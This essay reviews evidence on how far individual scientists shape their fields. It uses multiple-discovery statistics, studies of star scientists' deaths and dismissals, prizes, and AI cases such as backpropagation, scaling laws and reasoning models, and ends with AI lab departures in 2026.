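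Merton did not think great scientists were dispensable. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of less gifted scientists, who together would eventually make the same discoveries. His 1961 paper gave the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who learned that others had independently made at least 32 of his discoveries. It took 30 people to do so, some as eminent as Hermann von Helmholtz. Merton also warned that catalogues of multiple discoveries leave out everyone who worked on a problem and failed. Nobody knows how many capable people a problem needs before its solution becomes likely, so a discovery that looks inevitable when ten groups are working on it might not be with two.

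Critics have often objected that supposed duplicate discoveries are different findings. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn examined twelve scientists who had each grasped some part of the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850, and concluded that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. Modern searches for duplicates have a similar problem. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to find papers that later researchers had used in nearly the same way. Of the 80 papers they checked, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one breakthrough over several papers. That leaves 34 of the 80 in which someone else might have replaced the discoverer.

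Li and colleagues used a looser test. They counted papers as versions of the same breakthrough if later researchers cited them and stopped citing the same earlier paper. For example, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA independently of Watson and Crick. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements. Two papers can meet this test even if one relied on the other's data.

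### The Poisson model

The catalogues also omit discoveries made only once and ideas that nobody ever found. In 1963 Price, who later devised the citation model, suggested a way to estimate how many there are. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each picking at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. Some apples attract several hands and others none. If an idea receives m independent discoveries on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly k people find it, and so the chance that anyone does:

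$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!} \qquad P(\text{found}) = 1 - P(0) = 1 - e^{-m}$$

For 1,000 ideas and an m of 1, the formula gives 264 multiples, which happens to be the number Merton had collected.

| Independent discoverers | Ideas expected per 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
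| Six or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The match for pairs and triples is close. In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared the formula with both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. According to Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, the formula accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoverers each item had. Contrary to Ogburn and Thomas, he concluded that the course of science is largely undetermined, because if m is about 1, more than a third of possible discoveries never happen. A year later he tested three explanations (genius, the conditions of the time, and chance) against data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the conditions of the time.

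The model also shows how much one person matters. When m is 1, the field has a 63% chance of finding an idea (1 − e⁻¹). Without a scientist who supplies a tenth of the discovery rate, m falls to 0.9 and the chance to 59%. Without one who supplies half, m falls to 0.5 and the chance to 39%. Losing a scientist like Kelvin could therefore mean that the field misses many ideas altogether, while losing someone who contributes a tenth changes little.

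However, Merton's list contains more ideas with six or more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs is m/3, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 pairs imply an m of 0.85. The same kind of calculation gives 1.3 from triples and quadruples, and 1.8 from quadruples and quintuples. If every idea had the same m, these estimates would agree, apart from random variation. Li and colleagues found that Merton's list, a later list of 1,434 multiples by Simonton, and two modern datasets all had longer tails than a Poisson distribution allows. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, describes an extreme case, a result on choosing between forecasts that researchers had discovered at least 16 times since the 1950s. With an m of 1, fewer than one idea in 50 trillion would have exactly 16 discoverers.

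The most likely reason is that some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose half of all ideas have an m of 0.2 and half have an m of 1.8, so the average is still 1. The field finds 18% of the unpopular ideas and 83% of the popular ones. Without the scientist who supplies half the rate, it finds 10% and 59%. The field therefore loses nearly half of the unpopular ideas it would have found, but less than a third of the popular ones.

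### From chances to delays

Given enough time, a field might find most ideas, and then losing a scientist mainly causes delay. If everyone together would find an idea in T years on average, and one person supplies a share s of the rate, the average wait without that person is

$$T_{\text{without}} = \frac{T}{1-s}$$

If a field would take two years on average to find an idea, halving its rate of discovery would increase the average wait to four years. Reducing the rate by a tenth would increase it to about 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months.

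These averages include cases where someone else gets there first anyway, so losing the researcher causes no delay. The person with a tenth of the rate gets there first only one time in ten, but when they do, the rest of the field would have needed another 2.2 years on average. So a minor figure can make a large difference to one discovery and hardly any to the field's overall pace. The calculation assumes that rivals are no closer to success after a year of work than when they started. Real delays are probably shorter, because rivals are often halfway there, and in the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, the losers had already finished.

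Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, estimated how many rivals a typical project has. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects, Clancy put the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. An early version of Hill and Stein's study gave 2.9%.

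If an abandoned idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year of finding another discoverer, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. In the published version of Hill and Stein's study, 5% of projects were involved in races. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is also 5%, the chance that nobody finds the idea within 20 years is 36%. Clancy therefore thinks that most papers, if erased from history, would have no replacement for two decades. The Cold War provides some evidence for this, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

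But most papers matter little, and important ideas attract more researchers. Hill and Stein found that more groups work on a protein when its features suggest that a paper about it will be widely cited. In 2020 more than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine, according to INSEAD Knowledge. If someone else has a 10% chance of finding an idea each year, the chance that nobody has found it after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that a discovery is hardest to replace when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. Much of neural network research before 2012 fits that description, whereas dozens of well-funded groups have worked on large language models since 2020. So if one group missed an idea, we should expect others to have taken a long time to find it in the early years of deep learning and a short time now.

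### Backpropagation

How many people invented backpropagation depends on how strictly one defines it. The engineers Henry Kelley, in 1960, and Arthur Bryson, in 1961, worked backwards from the end of a flight to calculate how each earlier control setting affected the result. Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 as a way to trace rounding errors through a computer program. Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis as a way to fit statistical models, and published an application to neural networks in 1982. They used much the same mathematics but, like Kuhn's twelve scientists, they were not all making the same discovery, since Kelley and Linnainmaa were not trying to make a machine learn.

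Three versions of backpropagation for neural networks then appeared within five months. David Parker, who had filed an invention report at Stanford in 1982, issued a technical report at MIT in April 1985. In June, LeCun published a related method in French that passed back a target for each unit instead of an exact measure of its share of the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams circulated their report in September, a year before their famous paper in *Nature*. They acknowledged both Parker and LeCun, and there is no good evidence that any of the three copied another.

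Parker's report came more than ten years after Werbos's thesis, while the gaps between the three 1985 versions were two and three months. Few people were trying to train multilayer networks in 1974, but many were by 1985. Without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, the field would have had the method at least as early, because Parker and LeCun had already published. But it would have lacked the PDP group's success in spreading the method.

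### Scaling laws

Researchers had noticed regular gains from more data long before OpenAI. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used the results of small training runs to predict how well a classifier would do with more examples. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained language programs on up to a billion words and found that accuracy was still rising. The closest precedent came in December 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Californian laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition.

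Kaplan and colleagues published OpenAI's version in January 2020, about 26 months later. They cited the Baidu paper, so it was not an independent discovery. One of them, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu in 2014 and 2015, and has said he first noticed there that speech systems kept improving as he made them bigger. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, a separate group led by Jonathan Rosenfeld at MIT had published a way to predict error from model and data size.

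The scaling result didn't depend on OpenAI. It had been public for two years, but no company had spent heavily because of it. OpenAI's researchers added a formula for dividing computing power, then bet on scaling with GPT-3. Their influence came from acting on a known result, which counting independent discoverers doesn't measure.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November and the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024.

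DeepSeek's researchers did not have OpenAI's method for o1, which the company kept secret along with the model's raw reasoning. They reported that a model could develop long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers. In February 2024, seven months before o1, they had already published the learning algorithm they used. But they knew from o1 that the approach worked, and OpenAI had published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Knowing this removed much of the risk of working on the problem.

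OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told referees at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that may have included text those models generated.

| Earlier result | Later result | Gap | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
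| Werbos's thesis, 1974 | Parker's report, April 1985 | More than 120 months | Apparently independent |
| Parker's report, April 1985 | LeCun's paper, June 1985 | 2 months | Apparently independent |
| LeCun's paper, June 1985 | Rumelhart's report, September 1985 | 3 months | Apparently independent |
| Baidu's scaling paper, December 2017 | OpenAI's scaling paper, January 2020 | 26 months | Built on the earlier work |
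| OpenAI's o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, November 2024 | 2 months | Followed the public release |
| OpenAI's o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Followed the public release |

The four months between o1 and R1 show how quickly a rival could catch up, but they are a poor estimate of how long the field would have waited without OpenAI, because rivals were responding to OpenAI's work. OpenAI had also been working on the idea since at least November 2023, when Reuters reported on the project, then called Q*. R1 came out 14 months later. On the other hand, several laboratories were already using reinforcement learning for mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way. Without OpenAI, a delay of several months to two years seems plausible, but that is a guess.

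### The form a discovery takes

In the Poisson model, an idea is either found or not, so the model can't show how a discovery changes when someone else makes it. Leibniz's notation for calculus spread across continental Europe while British mathematicians kept to Newton's for more than a century, which cut them off from much of the work abroad. Li and colleagues note that Alonzo Church reached Turing's result on the limits of computation in 1936, using a different formalism, and suggest that science would still have advanced if Church's formalism had prevailed. It probably would have, but computer scientists might well have asked different questions if they had started from Church's system for manipulating functions instead of Turing's imaginary machine.

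Scaling laws are a more recent example. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that training data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of OpenAI's formula. If Baidu's version had become the standard, the discovery that error falls predictably with scale would have been the same, but OpenAI's rivals might not have trained their large models on too little text.

Researchers do not always build on the first discovery. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a published result until someone finds it again, so repeated discoveries improve the chance that anyone uses it. Kolata's forecasting result was repeatedly overlooked. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 after OpenAI's o1, but it let anyone download R1 and published a description of how it had trained the model. Within about a week, the AI company Hugging Face had started a public project to reproduce it. University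 researchers could inspect and retrain R1, which they couldn't do with o1. As a result, much of their work on reasoning models started from R1.

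## When a leading scientist dies, is dismissed or wins a prize

The years after a leading scientist's unexpected death show roughly what a field is like without that person, because the death has nothing to do with how promising the field's topics are. Other departures are harder to interpret because a scientist may abandon a topic that is running out of good questions, and the topic would then have declined even if the scientist had stayed.

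### How the comparison works

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that experienced an event, such as a leading scientist's death, with the change in a similar group that didn't. Counting papers before and after the death isn't enough, because topics rise and fall anyway.

Suppose that outsiders published 100 papers a year in certain subfields before the leading scientists there died, and 90 a year afterwards. The deaths seem to have cost ten papers a year. But in similar subfields whose leading scientists lived, the number fell from 100 to 80 over the same period. Without the deaths, the first group would probably have fallen to 80 too, so the deaths added ten papers a year: (90 − 100) − (80 − 100) = 10. As a percentage, the effect is

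$$\frac{90/100}{80/100} - 1 = 0.125$$

or 12.5%. Most of the studies below estimate the logarithm of this ratio, which here is about 0.118, while adjusting for the calendar year and for the age of the scientist or subfield.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had died. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the deaths. If the groups were already drifting apart, the estimated effect of the deaths would wrongly include that drift.

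### What collaborators lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this method to American life scientists. They used citations, grants, patents and honours to identify 10,349 stars, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists found 5,267 medical school faculty who had written papers with these 112, and matched almost all of them with similar co-authors of stars who lived.

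After a star's death, collaborators' output fell by about 8%, counting papers in frequently cited journals more heavily, or by about 5% when Azoulay and colleagues excluded papers written with the star. The published version of the study, from 2010, also gives a range of 5% to 8%. The loss became clear only after three or four years, and collaborators did not recover during the period studied. Temporary grief or disruption would have caused a quick fall and then a recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

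Collaborators lost more output when their research interests were closer to the star's. The quarter whose papers had the most keywords in common with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% for the rest. Collaborators also seemed to lose more when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. The economists found no clear additional loss among collaborators whose star had helped to award grants, had linked otherwise separate groups, or had trained them. We would expect these collaborators to have lost the most if stars had mattered mainly as gatekeepers.

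Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas, but they had no direct data on ideas and could not rule out that some stars had helped collaborators by influencing journal editors. They also measured how much people published, not which topics they chose. Their results therefore show that stars made their collaborators more productive, which is only part of steering a field.

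Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined which collaborators lose most. They studied 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 pairs of a dead scientist and a surviving co-author. To measure how different two people's expertise was, they first measured the distance between journals, from 0 for journals that cite the same sources in the same proportions to 1 for journals whose sources have nothing in common. The distance between researchers i and j is then the average distance between the journals of their papers:

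$$D_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a \sum_b n_i^a\, n_j^b\, d_{ab}}{n_i\, n_j}$$

Here researcher i has nᵢ papers, nᵢᵃ of them in journal a, and d_ab is the distance between journals a and b. Suppose a star has two papers in journal A and two in journal C, and a co-author has three in A and one in B. If the distances are 0.6 between A and C, 0.4 between A and B, and 0.8 between B and C, the distances for all 16 pairs of papers add up to 3.6 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 6, and the distance between the two researchers is 6/16, or about 0.38. Si and Wang left out joint papers because including them would make any two collaborators look alike.

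After a death, the closest 40% of co-authors lost 18.3% more of their journal-weighted output than co-authors at a middle distance. They also produced 10.6% fewer papers among the most cited 15%, relative to the middle group. The most distant 15% showed no clear loss of quality on either measure. But relative to the middle group, the number of papers fell by 11.1% for the closest co-authors and 13.5% for the most distant. Si and Wang attribute this to close colleagues losing a source of ideas and distant ones losing skills that are hard to replace, as when a geneticist loses a statistician.

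The quality result is the more convincing of the two because it agrees with the earlier finding on shared keywords. Si and Wang chose their three groups after looking at the data, although other cut-offs gave similar results. A formal test could not confirm that losses in quantity were larger at both extremes. They identified their stars by looking for people whose output had dropped from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three. Such people probably ran large laboratories, so losing one may differ from losing a more typical star.

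A star scientist's generosity may matter as well as expertise. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), the economist Alexander Oettl judged how helpful immunologists were by the thanks they received in other people's acknowledgements. He found that when a helpful scientist died, co-authors wrote just as many papers but the quality fell. When a productive but unhelpful scientist died, co-authors' output hardly changed. Acknowledgements are an imperfect guide, since people also thank the famous out of politeness. But if Oettl is right, citation counts can miss some of the people others most depend on.

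### What happens to the subfield

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea by studying the deaths of 452 elite life scientists between 1975 and 2003 and looking beyond their collaborators. The scientists died at 61 on average, and all had recently published or held a grant. About 41% died suddenly, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

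The economists defined each subfield by the content of its papers. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They then found similar papers with a tool in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, which compares titles, abstracts and keywords assigned by professional indexers. Each of the star's papers and the papers similar to it made up one subfield. For a 1998 paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores, the tool found 72 others.

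The researchers wanted to know whether some newcomers worked on the same question as a star but ignored the star's papers. They did not define subfields by citations, because that might have left these newcomers out. They compared 3,076 subfields whose star had died with 31,142 whose star was still living. To choose the comparison subfields, they matched the dead stars' papers with papers by living stars of a similar age, published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They excluded the stars' own papers from the counts.

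After a star died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more, relative to the comparison subfields. Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, they would write about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else about 97 instead of 89. The estimated overall rise was 5.2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. By five years after the death, the additional papers from non-collaborators had fully offset the collaborators' decline. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern.

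Activity in these subfields typically peaked about two years before the star's death and then fell in both groups, so subfields that had lost a star mostly declined more slowly than the others, as in the earlier example. The effect is also small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, and each star had about seven subfields, so an 8.6% increase comes to roughly two more papers a year for each star who died.

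The additional papers were unusually influential, and they drew on different sources:

| Papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| Most cited 1% of that year's papers | +38% |
| 95th to 99th percentile for citations | +26% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| Least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Papers that cite the star | +8% |
| Papers that don't cite the star | +16% |
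| Papers that cite earlier work in the subfield | −2% (could be chance) |
| Papers that cite only work from outside the subfield | +14% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions. The number of papers that closely resembled the star's rose by about 10%, while the number of less similar papers hardly increased. The newcomers brought in recent ideas from other areas and seldom overturned what the star had found. While alive, the stars therefore seem to have had more influence on how people approached the central questions than on which questions people asked.

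Citations may exaggerate how much better the new papers were, since a newcomer from a larger field brings readers who are likely to cite the work. The researchers could identify only US medical school faculty and people with NIH grants, so they counted some of the stars' foreign and industrial co-authors as non-collaborators. If these co-authors also published less after the death, the increase among true outsiders was larger than 8.6%.

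### Why outsiders had stayed away

The newcomers were mostly established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's existing rivals. Direct gatekeeping can't explain why they had stayed out before, because in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on NIH grant review panels and only three had edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of competing with a famous scientist put people off. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by 13% if the star had been in the more highly cited half, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% for the other half. The gap was wider when stars were split by grant income, with rises of 18% and 1%. But the death of a well-funded scientist also frees money for outsiders to win, which could also explain this gap. Journal editors and readers may have more attention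 to spare as well.

After a star scientist dies, the star's collaborators may continue to keep outsiders out of the subfield. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where fewer of the star's collaborators had recently served on grant panels, and showed no clear rise where more had. Outsiders also entered more readily when the subfield's papers were less alike and its authors worked together less. Many of these differences could be due to chance. They are also only correlations, because the deaths were random but the characteristics of the subfields were not.

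Nearly all the effect came from stars who died relatively young, which does not fit Planck's remark very well. If elderly scientists who clung to old ideas were the main obstacle, the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference. Perhaps outsiders had already stopped worrying about the older stars. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, so a star in decline may deter more good work than one at their peak.

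The newcomers' total output did not change, so they wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere. The deaths therefore steered these researchers to different topics, but nobody knows whether science as a whole gained. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that limiting entry might help a young subfield, because a small group can then build on shared assumptions.

### The Nazi dismissals

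In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants and political opponents, and most German professors were civil servants. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, estimated that by 1940 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians. The dismissed physicists had received 64% of citations to physics papers from before 1933. Losses varied greatly even within universities, which allowed Waldinger to compare departments. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists.

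Allied bombing then destroyed many university buildings between 1942 and 1945, so Waldinger could compare the loss of people with the loss of equipment in the same departments. Losing 10% of its staff lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on the typical spread between departments) in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had lost staff were still behind in 1980.

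Losing a scientist in the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for an average loss. By 1980 the affected departments had published about 9,600 fewer papers in leading journals than they otherwise would have, about eight times as many as the dismissed scientists themselves had written. The main reason was that the departments went on to hire weaker scientists. In the published version, *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) calls star scientists "key for attracting other successful scientists".

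In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues in the same department had no significant effect on their output, even if the colleagues shared their specialism. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This effect came only from co-authors who had worked together in the previous four years. In another version of the paper, Waldinger found that department quality mattered a great deal for doctoral students, who do not yet have networks elsewhere.

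These results fit the findings on the deaths of star scientists, whose collaborators at the same institution lost no more than collaborators elsewhere. A leading scientist seems to influence close collaborators, students and future hires much more than established colleagues who work nearby.

The dismissals are weaker evidence of how far a few researchers steer a whole field, because most of the scientists emigrated and the majority found posts at foreign universities. Einstein left Berlin but kept working in physics. Waldinger's estimates show how the dismissals changed where research took place, but not how physics would have developed if its leading figures had stopped work.

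### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the period from 1922 to 1992, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened letters from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish in foreign journals. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how the two communities developed differently. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

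Borjas and Doran attribute much of this difference to a few individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov began important work on probability in the 1930s, and over the next four decades he drew some of the country's best young mathematicians to Moscow State University. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, started a new branch of geometry. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did something similar in America for the study of multidimensional surfaces, and the Soviet Union never developed an equivalent school. The lasting differences between the two countries are some of the best evidence that individuals can steer a field for decades. But there were other causes. The Soviet state had little money for computers, and one American mathematician told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data.

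When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. Those who settled in America had a median of 13 papers from 1978 to 1991, compared with 3 for American mathematicians. Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had specialised in the same areas as the Soviets with Americans who hadn't. They measured this overlap mainly by the correlation between how an American's papers were spread across fields and how Soviet papers were. The correlation is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

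After 1992, an American with an index of 1 published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than expected, relative to an American with an index of 0. Over the 17 years to 2008, that adds up to about 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published. However, few people had an index near 1. The highest among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

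Americans in the affected areas also became less likely to produce very highly cited work, and more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, but there is no sign that total output rose much. Borjas and Doran attribute these results to limits on jobs, journal pages and readers' attention. Americans could benefit from Soviet ideas and still lose out to Soviet competition. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that the recent Soviet visits had been "fantastic".

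Others in the same area published less after eminent Soviet researchers arrived, whereas outsiders published more after a star died. The stars' collaborators were an exception, probably because they had gained ideas from the star that competitors had not.

### Winning a prize

Prizes let researchers study the opposite of a loss, because a winner gains status almost overnight. In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) examined 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the winners to 11,539 topics and matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in the ten years before the prize.

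The winners' topics began to grow faster the year after the prize, and their growth stayed higher for at least ten years. By then, they had about 40% more papers a year than the matched topics, 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more scientists from the most cited 5% of their discipline. Almost half the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so prizes may affect what people choose to study at the start of their careers. Growth was higher when a prize was specific to one discipline, came with money or rewarded recent work. In a sample of topics with NIH funding, grants did not rise after the prize, so they do not explain the growth.

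Jin and colleagues do not claim that prizes caused the growth. Committees may be good at recognising topics that are about to take off, and matching on past growth can't account for a breakthrough that the field has only just noticed. About 40% of the topics also failed to outgrow their matches. Jin and colleagues linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which must include some topics that the prize didn't honour.

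Prizes also affect what the winners do. *Prizes and Productivity*, by Borjas and Doran, compares winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40, with similarly brilliant contenders who missed out. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the winners published less because they spent time exploring unfamiliar subjects. Together with Jin's results, this means newcomers may be crowding into a topic just as the person who made it famous is leaving. A prize can therefore steer a field towards a winner's old interests, even if the winner would now advise people to work on something else.

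Prizewinners draw some of their additional attention away from other researchers. Jin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which winners' existing papers gained citations faster than expected after the prize, while papers by matched contenders received fewer than expected. The papers had not changed, so the prize probably changed how people divided their attention. This is direct evidence of a shift in credit, but it would be evidence of steering only if researchers also dropped the contenders' approaches, which citations alone can't show.

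Outsiders move into a subfield when its star dies, and they also flock to a topic when its star wins a prize. Both findings can be true if people like to work on a famous scientist's general topic but avoid that scientist's own subfield. The topics in Jin's study are generally much broader than the subfields in the study of star deaths, many of which contained fewer than 100 papers. The newcomers in Jin's study could also include the winner's students and co-authors, whereas the study of deaths counted collaborators separately. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by following the same scientists through a prize and a death.

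### How far the results apply to AI

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their 2019 findings to other fields. Most life scientists work in small, fairly independent groups, and a capable outsider can enter a subfield with an ordinary laboratory and a grant. The economists expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, because whoever controls the equipment decides who can use it. They also say it is unclear whether the findings apply to research in companies, where the market influences which problems people choose.

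When a leading biologist dies, outsiders with fresh approaches can start publishing on the same questions, but outsiders to a frontier AI laboratory can't use its computing power, whoever heads its research. We might therefore expect the death of a research head there to bring fewer outsiders into the area than a leading biologist's death does, and to change the area's direction less. But it might change the direction more if the successor has different views, because the successor inherits control of the same computing power. We can't tell from the life science results which is more likely.

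Large clinical trials are the closest comparison, since they also need costly shared infrastructure. Azoulay and colleagues found effects of about the same size in the tenth of subfields that relied most on trials as elsewhere. This is some evidence that the pattern holds in expensive research, but the estimates were imprecise. Trials also depend largely on public funders and cooperative groups, which are easier for outsiders to join than a private company.

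Waldinger's finding that people matter more than buildings may also be a poor guide to AI laboratories. Mathematicians in the 1930s needed little equipment, and physics was much cheaper than it is now. Losing 10% of its computing power might harm an AI laboratory more than losing 10% of its buildings harmed a German physics department. His findings on recovery seem more likely to apply. A company can buy more chips, but it may struggle for years to replace its best researchers with others as good.

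The effects on collaborators are hard to study in AI, because author lists no longer show who worked closely together. The stars in the first study of deaths had an average of 47 co-authors at medical schools over their whole careers, while Google's first Gemini report alone has more than a thousand authors. Si and Wang's measure of expertise would also work badly, since AI researchers with very different skills publish at the same few conferences. Still, researchers in any field learn from people who work on similar problems, so the decline in the quality of close collaborators' work is probably the finding most likely to carry over to AI.

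AI research also moves faster than the life sciences, where collaborators' losses took three or four years to become clear and newcomers took five years to make up for them. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so a laboratory's rivals might fill a gap before yearly publication data showed it.

Prizes are no easier to study in AI. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award after deep learning had already been growing rapidly for several years, and it would be hard to find five other topics in computer science with the same history of growth. The Soviet inflow may be a better guide to academic AI, where researchers also compete for limited jobs and attention. But universities can hire more people when a field is booming, which would leave more room for newcomers than American mathematics had in the 1990s.

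## Departures from AI laboratories

Leading AI researchers often change employers, and several of the most famous did so between May and September 2026. These moves are AI's closest equivalent to the sudden deaths of life scientists that economists study, but they are harder to learn from because the researchers chose when to leave and most still work on similar problems elsewhere.

### The moves of 2026

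Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later ran AI at Tesla. On 19 May 2026 he joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. According to *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* (henry, 2026), he went to the pre-training team to build a group that uses Anthropic's Claude models to speed up the team's research. In July he deleted his employers from his online profile, and many people thought he had resigned until he denied it (杨, 2026, *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*).

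Google lost two leading researchers in one week of June. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, was co-leading Google's Gemini models when he announced that he would join OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Chang (2026) reports in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that Shazeer will research methods of building models there. On 19 June John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his farewell message, he thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate (PYMNTS, 2026, *Google's Nobel-Winning AI Expert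 Departing for Anthropic*).

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind on 5 August and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. On the same day Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Nolan reported both changes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Google said they were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). On 9 September Albergotti reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models. His reasons were unclear.

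OpenAI had two waves of departures. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with them. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI, followed by John Schulman, another co-founder, and then Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, while Sutskever and Murati each started a company. Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

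### What companies pay for one person

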